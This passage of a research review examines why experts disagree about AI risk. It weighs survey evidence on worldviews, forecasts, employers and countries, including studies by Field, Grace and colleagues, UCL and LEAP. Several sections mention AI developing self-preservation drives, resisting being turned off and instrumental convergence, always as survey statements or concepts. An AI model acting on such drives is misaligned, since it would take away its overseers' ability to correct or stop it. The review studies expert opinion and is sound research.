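How the researchers recruited participants also makes the causes of the gap hard to identify. The concerned group contained no superforecasters and drew heavily on one social network, so any difference between the groups in forecasting experience, friendships or politics could have produced their different assumptions. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people take it as a sign of new evidence when peers they trust change their minds, but they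 accept that it could also reflect deference to the group.

### Tools and agents

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and proposed that they hold two views of what AI is. On the "controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can turn it off if it misbehaves, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so researchers should worry about catastrophe.

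Experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
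| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were more worried than the other experts, and they were also more likely to think that existing methods would lead to very capable systems and that people might be unable to turn them off. This fits the view that experts disagree over forecasts, because someone who believes both claims has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on their politics.

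But the safety group was tiny. Field reports it as 9.3% of the sample, and the published percentages and averages fit only seven or eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the survey. The gap between them and the academics on whether risks are overstated is too large to be chance, but it may reflect who joins that fellowship more than the views of safety researchers in general. The gap between academics and industry could easily be chance.

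Only about 10% of the people who received the survey by email replied. Experts with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, which would make the two sides look further apart than they are in the field as a whole.

The two "clusters" are also groups of beliefs, not groups of people. Field found them by checking which answers tended to go together, counting correlations as weak as 0.25. Many experts held beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

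Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance. Much of that weak correlation could come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry the most. It's also possible that people learn these terms because they are already worried.

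A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect, but the readings took under five minutes and only about 20 people finished each one.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a larger effect among the audience at a talk by Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause extinction. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments hadn't given higher estimates, so unfamiliarity didn't explain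 who was sceptical. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and some may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

These results suggest that hearing the arguments can shift newcomers' views, at least for an evening, but they give little reason to expect experts to converge. Most experts who have considered and rejected the arguments probably need new evidence, rather than another explanation, to change their minds.

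### Whether disputes over facts rule out worldviews

Koçak and colleagues contrast their findings with theories that attribute disagreement about risk to worldviews and moral values. They say those theories try to explain why people come to hold different beliefs, while they themselves look for where the arguments diverge. But they also say the theories would not have predicted their finding that guests disagree more over causes and forecasts than over values.

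That is a fair objection to a theory that experts disagree because they knowingly want different things. Value judgments made up only 11% of the root disagreements over existential risk, and they should have been among the most common if differing values caused most of the disagreement. Such values might lead some people to dismiss extinction because they would be happy for machines to replace humanity, or because they care only about people alive today.

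Cultural cognition predicts that experts will disagree over forecasts and causes, so this disagreement isn't a fair objection to it. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, cultural conflict mostly produces empirical disagreements about the consequences of policies, not moral disputes about their ends. Through identity-protective cognition, people's values affect which factual claims they find credible. People on both sides may want to prevent catastrophes and disagree only about what would cause one.

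In the water container experiment, for example, worldview affected the public's rulings. But someone defending a ruling against the aid workers would probably have argued that an abandoned container is "junk", and an opponent would have replied that a reusable one isn't. Anyone comparing their arguments would have found only a disagreement over a definition.

Another reason to expect few value judgments in arguments about existential risk is that forecasts need support from claims about what happens and why. "I distrust large companies" is no reason to think that AI will kill everyone, and a competent speaker wouldn't offer it as one. So even if every guest had chosen a side because of their politics, their arguments would still consist mainly of facts, forecasts and causal claims. The conclusions about companionship, by contrast, were often about what is good for people, so values had an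 obvious place in those arguments.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the complaint that people leave their values unstated, and offer two defences. One is that their method recovers unstated premises, including the many that are value judgments. This answers the complaint for values that form part of an argument, such as the assumption that inequality is harmful. But a motive for believing a premise isn't a premise. If a guest expects gradual progress because all their friends do, the argument is complete without mentioning the friends, and there is no reason for a model that fills in missing steps to add them.

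Defenders of this view also argue that participants in the adversarial collaboration had weeks to reveal any unstated values, yet the project still traced their disagreement to forecasts and causal models. This makes it less likely that they were concealing a moral disagreement. But people usually don't notice identity-protective cognition in themselves, so participants couldn't have reported it however long they talked. The Forecasting Research Institute is itself more cautious. It says the lack of convergence raises the question of how much people's beliefs depend on explicit arguments, and how much on hard-to-express worldviews or on motives unrelated to the evidence.

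People may also be less candid about values in public. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* points out that the norms of liberal debate discourage people from appealing to partisan ideas of the good. Some anonymous comments in Field's survey were more openly political than the arguments on the podcast. One expert wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", much as Douglas would expect of an egalitarian. Another complained that the United States was restricting AI development when "enemy nations" were already overtaking it. A few selected comments can't show how common such attitudes are, but they show that some experts react politically to the subject.

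None of this is evidence that worldviews shaped the experts' forecasts. The judges' worldviews had no detectable effect on their legal rulings, and the same may be true of AI experts when they answer technical questions. The podcast study and the adversarial collaboration make a strong case that experts' ratings rest on their forecasts and causal beliefs, but they don't establish where those beliefs came from.

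### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would measure experts' worldviews with Kahan's scales and check whether those worldviews predict the experts' forecasts about AI. If worldviews affect risk ratings by shaping forecasts, comparing only experts who make the same forecasts would hide that effect. Similarly, comparing only regulators and developers with the same attitudes could hide an effect of their jobs.

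A correlation between worldviews and forecasts wouldn't show which came first, so it would help to look for beliefs that go together without a logical reason. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural “fact polarization” trumps cultural “value” polarization* notes that the evidence on whether nuclear waste can be buried safely is unrelated to the evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Yet people's answers to such questions tend to go together, in line with their cultural commitments. The beliefs in Field's clusters do have a logical connection, because they support one another. If AI has no goals of its own, for example, it's easier to turn off and less likely to cause a catastrophe. But if experts' forecasts of AI progress went with their beliefs about nuclear waste and the death penalty, no causal model of AI could explain the pattern.

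An experiment could go further by showing AI experts the same safety test and results, but telling half of them that the findings support strict licensing of AI companies and the other half that they support letting anyone download the models. Everyone would then rate how sound the method was. The policy a finding supports has no bearing on the quality of the test. If individualists thought less of the method when told the findings supported licensing, and egalitarians thought more of it, their worldviews would be affecting how they judge technical evidence.

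The forecast explanation needs its own test, because experts may cite forecasts that don't support their ratings. One test is to record in advance how much an event would change someone's estimate. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. They see a 20% chance of some earlier event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, they will raise their estimate to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

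Suppose the event happens and the person stays at 25%, explaining that it mattered less than they had thought. One such case could be an honest correction. But if many experts did this, and mainly when the news was unwelcome to people with their worldview, their ratings were probably not based on the forecasts they gave as reasons.

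## Do AI experts' ratings differ by employer and profession?

Several large surveys since 2023 have recorded where AI experts work or what they study, and they show little difference between researchers in industry and at universities. Where the two groups differ, industry researchers aren't always less worried. There were bigger gaps between safety researchers and everyone else in Field's small survey, and between industry guests and academics on the podcast. But most of the large surveys covered AI's capabilities or let each person name only one worry, so experts in different jobs may still disagree about how likely and how bad particular harms are.

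### Researchers in industry and at universities

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Some estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia.

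All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task. The industry median was slightly higher for extremely good outcomes (12.75% against 10%) and for outcomes that are good on balance (30% against 25%). The medians for neutral, bad and extremely bad outcomes were the same.

Medians can hide a difference between groups because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 30% of one group and 45% of another put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, both medians could still be 5%. Industry researchers were also less likely to respond. Their share of respondents was 61% as large as their share of nonrespondents, and those who didn't respond may have held different views from those who did.

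Estimates differed more by how much people had thought about the subject than by where they worked. The median estimate for extinction was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. An appendix table shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The 71% can hardly be right, because in another table the median estimate for the same outcomes is 5% among people who had thought more. Grace and colleagues seem to have swapped two figures, in which case the true comparison is 41% to 34%.

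A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations and the rest in industry or government. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later compared some of the answers by employer.

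Respondents wrote down the one thing about AI that worried them most. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand, and 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in academia and industry. But if a fifth of the respondents worked in industry, the survey could easily have missed a gap of 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared with 3.4%.

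The two groups did differ on some other worries. Hype worried 7% of industry researchers and 4% of the others, a difference that is probably real. Job losses worried 9% and 7% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Environmental harm was the main worry of 2% of university researchers and almost nobody in industry. This last difference is based on few people, since only about 50 respondents named the environment. If the sectors had been equally concerned, about ten of those respondents would have worked in industry.

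Employers' interests could explain industry researchers' silence about the environment, because AI companies run the data centres that use the electricity. Those interests don't explain the researchers' worry about hype, because companies gain from exaggerated claims about AI. Staff who had adopted their employer's interests should worry about such claims less than academics do. Industry researchers may see more often how products fall short of what their sellers promise.

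People in industry were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This fits an affiliation effect, although it is an opinion about the public rather than a risk rating. The groups were close even on a policy that would directly affect companies' costs. In industry, 43% thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their text or images, compared with 47% in academia.

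Researchers' worries were easier to predict from their forecasts about AI than from their employers. Among those who considered artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of aligning AI with human values as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The first group named hype less often, at 2% compared with 10%. This fits the view that experts disagree about risk because they expect different things from AI.

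### Researchers and the public

The gap between researchers and the public is larger, but it mainly concerns benefits. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers but 36% of the public said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

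The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, so the exact differences mean little. But in American surveys for the Pew Research Center, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found a similar gap in optimism, with 76% of AI experts expecting to benefit personally from AI, compared with 24% of adults.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the people closest to AI are more uncertain about it than people further away. Their survey shows that researchers disagree with one another, but each researcher may still be quite sure of their own view. On the question about training data, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% in a poll of the British public.

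### Forecasts by profession

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly forecasting survey that began in June 2025, covers more professions. Its first waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

LEAP's organizers compared every pair of expert groups on questions where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to do so by chance. The organizers concluded that the four groups largely predict similar futures, despite wide disagreement within each group.

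The LEAP results are good evidence that any differences between groups are small. In the nanotechnology survey, health and safety scientists differed from developers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If every pair of LEAP groups had differed by that much on every question, roughly 40% of the comparisons should have been statistically significant. Only 7.8% were, which suggests that the typical gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Both estimates assume that nearly everyone answered every question and that the organizers used a standard test for comparing averages.

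The result is weak evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The heads of such companies forecast faster progress than the panel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost everyone at almost everything. The average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. But chief executives make their forecasts in public, with investors listening, so the difference could reflect their role, their information or what they want others to believe.

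LEAP asked about AI's overall effects again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treats the experts as one group, so its results can't show whether economists and industry staff now disagree. They do allow a comparison with the superforecasters:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
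| Average importance of AI by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts of AI's importance. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 8 on the importance scale, which means it is as significant as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will go higher. The two groups differed more about whether AI's effects will be good. The published percentages suggest that about 53 superforecasters answered, so the 12-point gap over AI's overall impact could be chance, but the gap over its effect on relationships probably isn't. On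 relationships, the experts were much closer to the public than to the superforecasters.

All three groups also made similar forecasts of AI progress, but these were probably too low. They forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR, an organization that tests AI models, put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

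### Why ratings of harm may still differ

People who forecast AI's capabilities can extend the same trend from the same public test results, and they find out within months or years whether they were right. People who rate a harm must also judge who will use the capability, whether safeguards will hold and how bad the result would be. Few of these judgments can be based on a published trend, and people in different professions know about different parts of the problem.

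Two hypothetical experts, Gita and Hal, both see a 60% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Gita builds safety filters and thinks they'll stop nearly everyone, so she puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 2% if the capability exists. Hal has worked in public health and has seen how slowly governments respond to outbreaks, so he puts it at 10%. Their overall estimates are therefore 1.2% and 6%.

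Gita and Hal would agree perfectly on LEAP's question about capability, but their answers to a survey like the Delphi study would differ by a factor of five. The adversarial collaboration showed the same pattern on a larger scale.

So LEAP's finding may not hold for risk ratings. The pair of 5% medians from 2023 is still the most direct evidence that employers make little difference to ratings of harm, and the UCL survey offers some support. Among people who publish AI research, the typical gap between industry and academia was probably a few percentage points at most. No comparable evidence exists for government officials, company executives or frontier company staff who don't publish.

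Both surveys are also old for the field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that even the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the views of industry and academic researchers may have diverged or shifted together.

### How the question makes the headline

Newspapers reported that researchers in the 2023 survey see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The UCL team reported that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. Both teams surveyed people who had published AI papers, less than ten months apart.

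The two results are compatible because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already doing damage. In the UCL survey, the most common answer, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of responses.

The ranking also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Besides the 3.4% for existential risk, 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety problems, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Combined, these categories would total 12% and top the list, though the total may count some people twice, and not all of them had a catastrophe in mind. Other categories would also grow if combined, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

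Still, the answers to the open question give some reason to doubt how firmly researchers believe in the 5%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than almost anyone expects from misinformation. A researcher who accepted that figure and compared dangers by expected deaths would have named extinction. Many may care less about distant dangers, or they may have given a probability only because the form required one.

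The two surveys' results are much closer where their questions are alike. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. It also came first when the UCL team asked respondents to choose from a list of possible harms, with 77% selecting it.

Each team's choice of question suited its own institution. AI Impacts, which led the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk, according to O'Donovan and colleagues, and its funders for the project included Open Philanthropy. The UCL team works in science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. It set out to learn whether the public debate represents what AI researchers think, and it presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention given to speculative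 dangers in AI safety. The survey teams' institutions seem to have affected the headlines more than the respondents' employers did.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticized the 2023 survey:

- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American society of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them took the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and that some told respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything.
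- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it.
- Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the sample left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She answered the charge of bias by saying that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that views within AI Impacts vary more than people think.

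Mitchell was right that senior people were less likely to respond to the survey. Authors with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. But 59% of the highly cited authors who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% of all respondents who did.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run outcomes but not to the separate questions on extinction, which drew similar or higher estimates. His own refusal raises a different problem, nonresponse. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and some of them may have shared his objections. If all of them had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share of researchers giving it at least 10% would have fallen from 38% to 32%, still a large minority. A calculation like this can't account for the more than 80% of invited researchers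 who never opened the survey.

Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because small changes in wording did affect the results. In one random group, 47% put the chance of future AI causing extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. In another, 51% put the chance of such a disaster happening because people can't control AI at 10% or more, though this is only one way the first event could happen. The four-point difference might be chance, but the narrower event should have received lower estimates.

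The wording of the question moved the forecast by about 70 years. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, even though these are nearly the same event.

### Values among AI scientists

No published study appears to have given AI experts Kahan's worldview scales and compared the scores with their ratings of particular AI risks. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) came closest. It surveyed about 2,200 scientists in the United States who had published research related to AI. The scientists rated how likely AI was to worsen inequality, give some people too much power, threaten personal liberties and displace workers. They also placed themselves on liberal–conservative scales for social and economic issues,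 and said how far they thought scientists know what is good for the public.

Bao then added sets of factors to a regression one at a time, to see how much each improved the prediction of a scientist's average risk rating:

| Factors added | Additional variance explained |
|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.8% |
| Age and sex | 0.6% |
| Political ideology and attitudes to scientific authority | 4.6% |
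| Attention to political and science news | 3.5% |
| Research field and collaboration across fields | 0.7% |

Values predicted the ratings better than profession did, though neither predicted them well. Bao's coefficients imply that a scientist at the liberal end of both political scales would rate the risks about 0.8 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than an otherwise similar scientist at the conservative end. Life scientists rated them about 0.16 points lower than computer scientists did, and physical and social scientists didn't clearly differ from computer scientists.

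The 4.6% is close to the 5 to 10% that Sjöberg attributed to worldviews in general. But egalitarians would be expected to stress all four risks, and liberals tend to be more egalitarian. The survey included no danger that hierarchists or individualists should rate higher, such as misuse by outsiders or over-regulation, so it can't show whether values determine which risks scientists worry about or only how worried they are overall. Bao also entered values before research field, so the regression attributes any variance the two share to values.

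Scientists who saw more risk in AI hardly differed from the others in how much benefit they saw. This counts against the idea that they were reporting one overall feeling about AI. Their average ratings of the four risks were within 0.2 points of those from an American public sample two years earlier, but the scientists rated the benefits much higher than the public did. That matches what the UCL team found in Britain.

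O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave their computing students questions adapted from Kahan's, but asked about support for AI rather than risk. In a simple exploratory analysis, more individualist students tended to be more supportive of AI, as individualists among the public were.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also looked for signs that technology workers favour whatever is good for their industry. The students saw more benefit to society than the public did in driverless cars (by 1.29 points on a five-point scale) and in automating work (by 0.76 points). But they saw slightly less benefit in systems that recommend news and products, whereas simple self-interest would have led them to see more, because these systems earn technology companies a great deal of money.

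### A study that could settle the question

A single study could test the effects of worldviews and employers together. Researchers would recruit experts from companies, universities, governments and safety organizations, and ask them Kahan's questions before any questions about AI. Every expert would then rate the same list of risks, including some that people with each worldview are expected to stress. For each risk, the experts would estimate the probability of a precisely described event and separately rate how bad it would be, to keep their values out of the forecast.

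The experts would also take a short factual test about current AI systems and past incidents. If two groups gave different ratings overall, but people from both groups with the same test score agreed, the difference would probably come from knowledge. The researchers should publish the results with and without adjusting for test scores, since experts may have learned some of what the test measures through their jobs.

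A survey of about 160 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting a link between worldview and ratings of a risk if worldview explained 5% of the variance in those ratings. The Delphi study had 163 self-declared specialists on lack of transparency, so adding Kahan's 12 short questions might have been enough to detect a link of that size for that risk.

The effect of employers is harder to measure, because the researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly for years and wait for some of them to change jobs. They could then treat each answer as a sum:

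rating = person's usual level + change shared by everyone that year + effect of current employer + chance

Suppose a group of university researchers join frontier AI companies, and their average estimate of the probability of some catastrophe falls from 20% to 14%. Over the same period, the average among similar researchers who stay at their universities falls from 20% to 18%. The new jobs would account for 4 of the 6 percentage points if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

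Earlier rounds of the survey could test that condition. If the movers' estimates were already falling faster a year before they left, their opinions may have led them to the job. Later rounds would help separate interest, socialization and knowledge. People who were laid off would be especially informative, since they didn't leave because of their views.

The study would need about 110 people changing jobs in the same direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, if individual estimates typically shift by 15 points between rounds for unrelated reasons. If 3% of the university researchers joined a frontier company each year, the study would have to follow about 1,200 of them for three years. LEAP's organizers plan to run their panel for that long, but it began with only 339 experts across all professions. Grace et al. and O'Donovan et al. each recruited more than 2,400 people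 for a single survey, so a panel of the necessary size looks feasible if enough members keep answering.

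## Do AI risk ratings differ by country?

Most studies that compare countries' views of AI have surveyed the public, and only a few figures exist for experts. The public surveys can show whether people from different countries see AI differently, but not whether experts from those countries differ in the same way. AI researchers everywhere read the same papers and publish at the same conferences, and many have moved abroad. American judges divided by worldview over global warming but not over legal questions, and shared training could narrow national differences among AI experts in the same way.

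### Researchers from different regions

Grace and colleagues asked the researchers in their 2023 survey where they had studied as undergraduates. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster was 10% among those who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

The underlying gap may be much smaller than a factor of two, because most people answer in round numbers. If 51% of one group and 45% of another gave 10% or more, their medians would probably be 10% and 5%.

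Researchers who had studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other researchers did. That could explain why they gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, since an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. Nobody appears to have checked whether the regional gap in those estimates disappears among researchers who expect the same date.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the difference in forecasts was already present in the survey's first round, in 2016, when Asian respondents expected such machines in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The medians for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) list regional differences among the patterns that persisted over the years, but the gap seems to have shrunk from 44 years in 2016 to 11 in 2023. Forecasts overall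 also shortened, from 45 years to 24, but that explains only part of the narrowing. The comparison is rough, because the 2016 figure compares Asia with North America and the 2023 figure compares it with every other region. Still, national cultures change slowly, so a gap that shrinks this fast probably has causes besides culture.

A researcher's country can also mean either where they came from or where they live. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports both for about 540 AI researchers. It found that 49% came from Asia but only 18% lived there, while 15% came from North America and 45% lived there. At least three in five of the researchers from Asia must therefore have lived elsewhere. So the 10% median probably reflects answers from many people who work in American or European institutions, and it may not match opinion in Chinese or Indian laboratories. A survey could separate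 the effects of upbringing and workplace by comparing researchers from China who stayed, those who moved to the United States, and their American-born colleagues.

The evidence about researchers inside China is mostly anecdotal. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. A professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants from Germany and the United Kingdom expressed similar scepticism. The study treats these national contrasts as speculative, and some are one person's impression of other people's opinions. The interviews don't necessarily conflict with the survey, since someone can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that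 an intelligence explosion will follow.

Some Chinese experts worry about catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a review of public statements, found that an influential minority of Chinese scholars had raised the issue of existential risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed that China's new AI safety association gave prominence to experts who seemed genuinely concerned about it. But neither source reports how common this concern is or how likely these experts think such a catastrophe is.

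Experts in different countries may also mean different things by the same risk. The 2024 review quotes a Chinese standards committee that lists content violating "core Socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, among the main security risks of AI-generated text. If a Chinese official and an American both rate harmful information as a severe risk, the official could be thinking of dissent and the American of state propaganda.

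Larger expert surveys haven't established whether AI risk ratings differ by country. Karanam reports only combined figures for researchers in more than 90 countries, and the Delphi panel had only 17 members known to be in Asia.

### Germany and China

The team that compared German experts with the German public also compared people from Germany and China. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the same 71 scenarios to 52 Germans and 60 Chinese. These are the averages, again on a scale from −100 to 100:

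| Dimension | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Risk | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Benefit | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Overall value | 19.7 | −11.9 |

The German and Chinese participants disagreed less clearly about what AI will do than about whether it would be risky, useful or good. The gap in likelihood could be due to chance, but the other three gaps probably aren't. For example, Germans rated the risk of humans losing control of AI at 70, and Chinese participants rated it at 7. Only about a dozen people in each group rated each scenario, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

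Brauner and colleagues also estimated how ratings of risk and benefit related to ratings of overall value. Across the scenarios, a 10-point rise in risk was associated with a fall in value of 3.4 points in Germany and 4.6 in China. A 10-point rise in benefit was associated with a rise in value of 7.2 points in Germany and 4.8 in China. They conclude that Germans gave more weight to benefits than risks, while Chinese participants weighed the two about equally. But the difference between the countries in the weight on risk could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the weight on benefit is statistically borderline.

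Most of the gap in overall value between China and Germany remains when a scenario is rated neutral on both risk and benefit. The estimated value of such a scenario is about 10 in China and −10 in Germany, which accounts for roughly 21 of the 32 points between the two countries' averages. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government might explain this difference, but they didn't measure trust.

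Not all the evidence suggests that Chinese respondents are generally more optimistic about AI. The two groups had almost identical scores for positive attitudes on a standard AI questionnaire. Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier German–Chinese comparison, by Sindermann and others, that found greater acceptance of AI in China but no clear difference in fear of it.

These results would be a poor guide to experts' views. They imply that researchers from China would be less worried about AI than Western ones, but researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction. The comparison is inexact because Asia is much larger than China and the questions were different.

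### Fear of AI in 20 countries

*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each country, in samples representative by age and sex. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

Average fear of AI was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The countries agreed more on which jobs they feared AI doing most and least. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

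Dong and colleagues drew 20 random groups of 500 from the whole sample, ignoring nationality, to see how much national averages would vary by chance. The variance among these groups' averages was between 1.0 and 4.2, depending on the job. Among the countries' averages it was between 13.2 and 37.1, so the countries differ by more than chance would explain.

The differences between countries are small, however, compared with the differences between people in the same country. Averages of 500 random people should have about 1/500 of the variance of individual answers, which implies that individual answers have a variance of roughly 500 to 2,100. On that estimate, country accounts for at most about 7% of the variance in people's fear of AI in any of the six jobs, similar to the 5 to 10% that Sjöberg attributed to worldviews.

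Dong and colleagues propose that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the traits the job needs. They tested this in three steps:

1. Participants rated how far a good doctor, judge and so on should have each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence.
2. They rated how far AI, at its full potential, could have each trait.
3. The researchers counted the traits on which AI's score was at least as high as the job's.

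Suppose someone thinks a judge should score 95 for fairness and 80 for competence, and that AI could score 70 for fairness and 90 for competence. AI then matches the job on competence but not on fairness. The more of the eight traits it matches, the less that person should fear an AI judge.

This explanation competes with the worldview explanation because it doesn't depend on political differences. Two egalitarians could disagree about AI doctors because only one of them believes a machine can be sincere. National differences in fear would come from different ideas about jobs and machines. But worldviews could still influence those ideas, for instance if egalitarians expect more tolerance from a manager than hierarchists do. Dong and colleagues didn't control for ideology, so their results can't rule this out.

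The model explained only 0.4% of the variance in individual fear, but 40% of the variance in average fear for each job in each country. Averaging cancels out personal differences, as it did in the psychometric studies. Much of the 40% also reflects some jobs causing more fear everywhere, and the figure fell to 15% once the model allowed for this. In China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, having more matches was not associated with less fear.

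### Britain and the Gulf

A smaller comparison shows that which country worries more can depend on the technology. *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, by Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, surveyed 316 people in the United Kingdom and 323 in the Arab Gulf states in late 2023. Gulf participants were more worried than British participants about cleaning robots, averaging 3.4 against 2.6 on a six-point scale of concern about risks. They were less worried about smart cars, averaging 4.1 or 4.3 against 4.4 or 5.2, depending on how much the car did by itself.

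In both places, people who saw more risk in a machine also had more ethical concerns about it, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. Rahman and colleagues cite the Germany–China study as evidence that Germans emphasized risks over benefits, but the study found the reverse.

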